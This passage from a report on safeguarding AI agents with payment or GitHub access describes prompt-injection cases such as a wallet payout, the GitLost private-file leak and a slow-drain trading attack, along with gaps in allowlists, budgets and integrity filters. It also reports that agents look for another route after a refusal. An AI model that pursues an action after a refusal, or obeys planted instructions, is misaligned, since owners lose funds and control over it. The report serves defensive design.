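Bankr's software paid out the tokens from Grok's wallet when no recipient list or effective limit blocked the transfer. Bankr now advises using a separate account for each production agent, so that a mistake can't affect the owner's other funds. Its recipient list also has a cooldown period. If this delays new entries, it gives the owner time to notice an address that doesn't belong there.

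These products appear to have no published attack tests. The closest evidence comes from Ghosh's study, in which an allowlist resembling many of these products stopped 71.4 per cent of attacks and blocked a sixth of harmless activity.

### Approval on a separate device

A person can make the final decision on a screen that the agent doesn't control. Ledger makes small devices that store private keys. Its Agent Stack lets an agent read balances and draft a swap, but the owner must approve the swap on the device (The Block, *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions*, July 2026). Anchorage Digital, which holds digital assets for institutions, requires several people to approve each withdrawal and tells customers never to let an agent be one of the approvers. It also recommends starting with read-only keys.

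This arrangement protects the key well, since a misled agent can't sign anything. A separate screen also reduces the risk that the agent's explanation will mislead the person, as it could in the tests with forged authorship. The person still has to compare the address on the device with a trusted record.

People also approve too much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

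A long run of approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The study notes that agents look for another route after being refused, so a single refusal may only lead to a differently worded request. It suggests designing approval screens to show whether an action can be undone. This matters for blockchain payments, which can almost never be undone.

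Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may be dangerous because of how it combines with earlier ones, which a screen showing only the latest action can't reveal. Sharing a folder looks routine unless the person knows that the agent has just copied private files into it.

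Human approval works best when requests are rare. In a survey of agents that buy and sell, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a "supervised" level at which the agent carries out approved kinds of transaction within strict limits and people decide only the exceptions. A company could let its agent pay listed suppliers up to a cap and require approval for any new address. The reviewer would then see a few unusual requests a month and could realistically check each one carefully.

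### Reading and writing on GitHub

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows assuming that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access to GitHub. Separate containers hold the keys for GitHub and the language model and make the authenticated calls for the agent. A firewall limits which sites the agent can contact. These measures should prevent the simplest credential thefts, in which an agent reads a key and posts it publicly.

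The agent can't post or change anything directly. It submits requests, and after it finishes, ordinary code discards forbidden ones and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with permission to write then carries out the rest. The default caps for each run, listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, include one new issue, one comment and five requests to add labels, so a misled agent can't flood a project with comments.

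The caps do little against leaks. In the GitLost demonstration, an agent with access to private repositories published a private file in a single permitted comment. Splitting reading and writing into separate jobs doesn't guarantee that a person reviews the result, because a project can let the second job publish comments or even merge code automatically.

GitHub also filters what the agent reads, according to who wrote it. GitHub assigns each item a trust level, and a workflow receives only items at or above the level its developer chooses:

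| Minimum level | Whose text the agent receives | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Anyone's, once it is part of the main code | Reviewing and changing code |
| Approved (default for public repositories) | Also that of owners, members and collaborators | Answering maintainers, updating documentation |
| Unapproved | Also that of people who have contributed code, including first-time contributors | Sorting issues from regular contributors |
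| None | Everyone's, except blocked users | Detecting spam |

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that the filter uses GitHub's own record of the author because rewording can get text past a filter that looks for suspicious content but can't change that record. The record also lets the filter remove a comment from a stranger pretending to be a maintainer before the agent can misread it.

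The default setting excludes reports from people whom public issue trackers exist to serve. Someone who has never contributed to a project belongs to the lowest level, so the agent never receives their bug report. Even the "unapproved" setting, which GitHub suggests for sorting community issues, excludes it. To include such reports, the project must either accept everyone's text or have a maintainer mark each report as safe first, and marking them takes much of the time the agent was meant to save.

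GitHub Next also says the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories and lets through anything posted from a maintainer's hijacked account. The filter is off by default in private repositories. GitHub logs each item the filter removes, so a project can check how much useful text it is losing. There appears to be no published figure for how many attacks the filter stops.

### What still gets through

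Small losses can add up while each one stays within the rules. In Ghosh's slow drain, the agent made 20 to 30 trades on an attacker's exchange, each losing about 1.8 per cent. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. With one, the first trade was refused in one of the ten variations, and in the other nine the session budget stopped the drain after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. The budget resets each session, so if a session lasted a day, an attacker could take up to $150,000 in 30 days.

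A smaller budget would also stop legitimate work sooner, because ordinary trading costs count towards it. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and the budget ran out in three of them, after 23 to 31 transactions. He suggests letting the budget grow with the amount traded. But an attacker who controls the agent could then raise the budget by making the agent trade more, so the owner would still need a fixed ceiling.

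A list of approved recipients fails when it contains a wrong entry. If an agent may add a new supplier's address from an emailed invoice, one convincing fake gets the attacker's address permanently approved. The agent's owner should confirm each new address through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a phone number already on file. A correct entry can also become dangerous later, for example when the owner of an approved contract replaces its code.

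Attackers can misuse correct entries too. In 8 of Yu and colleagues' 288 protected runs on banking tasks, a planted command still caused a payment to someone the user had paid before. The attacker gained nothing directly, but the user lost the money unless the recipient returned it. Ghosh's guard has a similar gap because it doesn't count payments to approved payees as losses. In the test, a misled agent could have sent one payee up to $20,000 that the wallet's owner didn't owe.

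Bad trades are harder to catch. If an agent sells $10,000 worth of shares at the market price because of a false report that a chief executive was arrested, the account receives about $10,000 in cash, so a check of the kind Ghosh proposes would find almost no loss. The loss appears only when the report turns out to be false and the price recovers. Limiting how much the agent may sell in a day reduces the damage, but it restricts sales after a true report just as much.

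Ordinary code can further restrict payments by matching each invoice to an order that a person has already entered in the company's records. An approved supplier's address and an amount under the cap would then no longer be enough. The agent would also have to ask someone before paying for anything that wasn't ordered in advance, such as an emergency repair.
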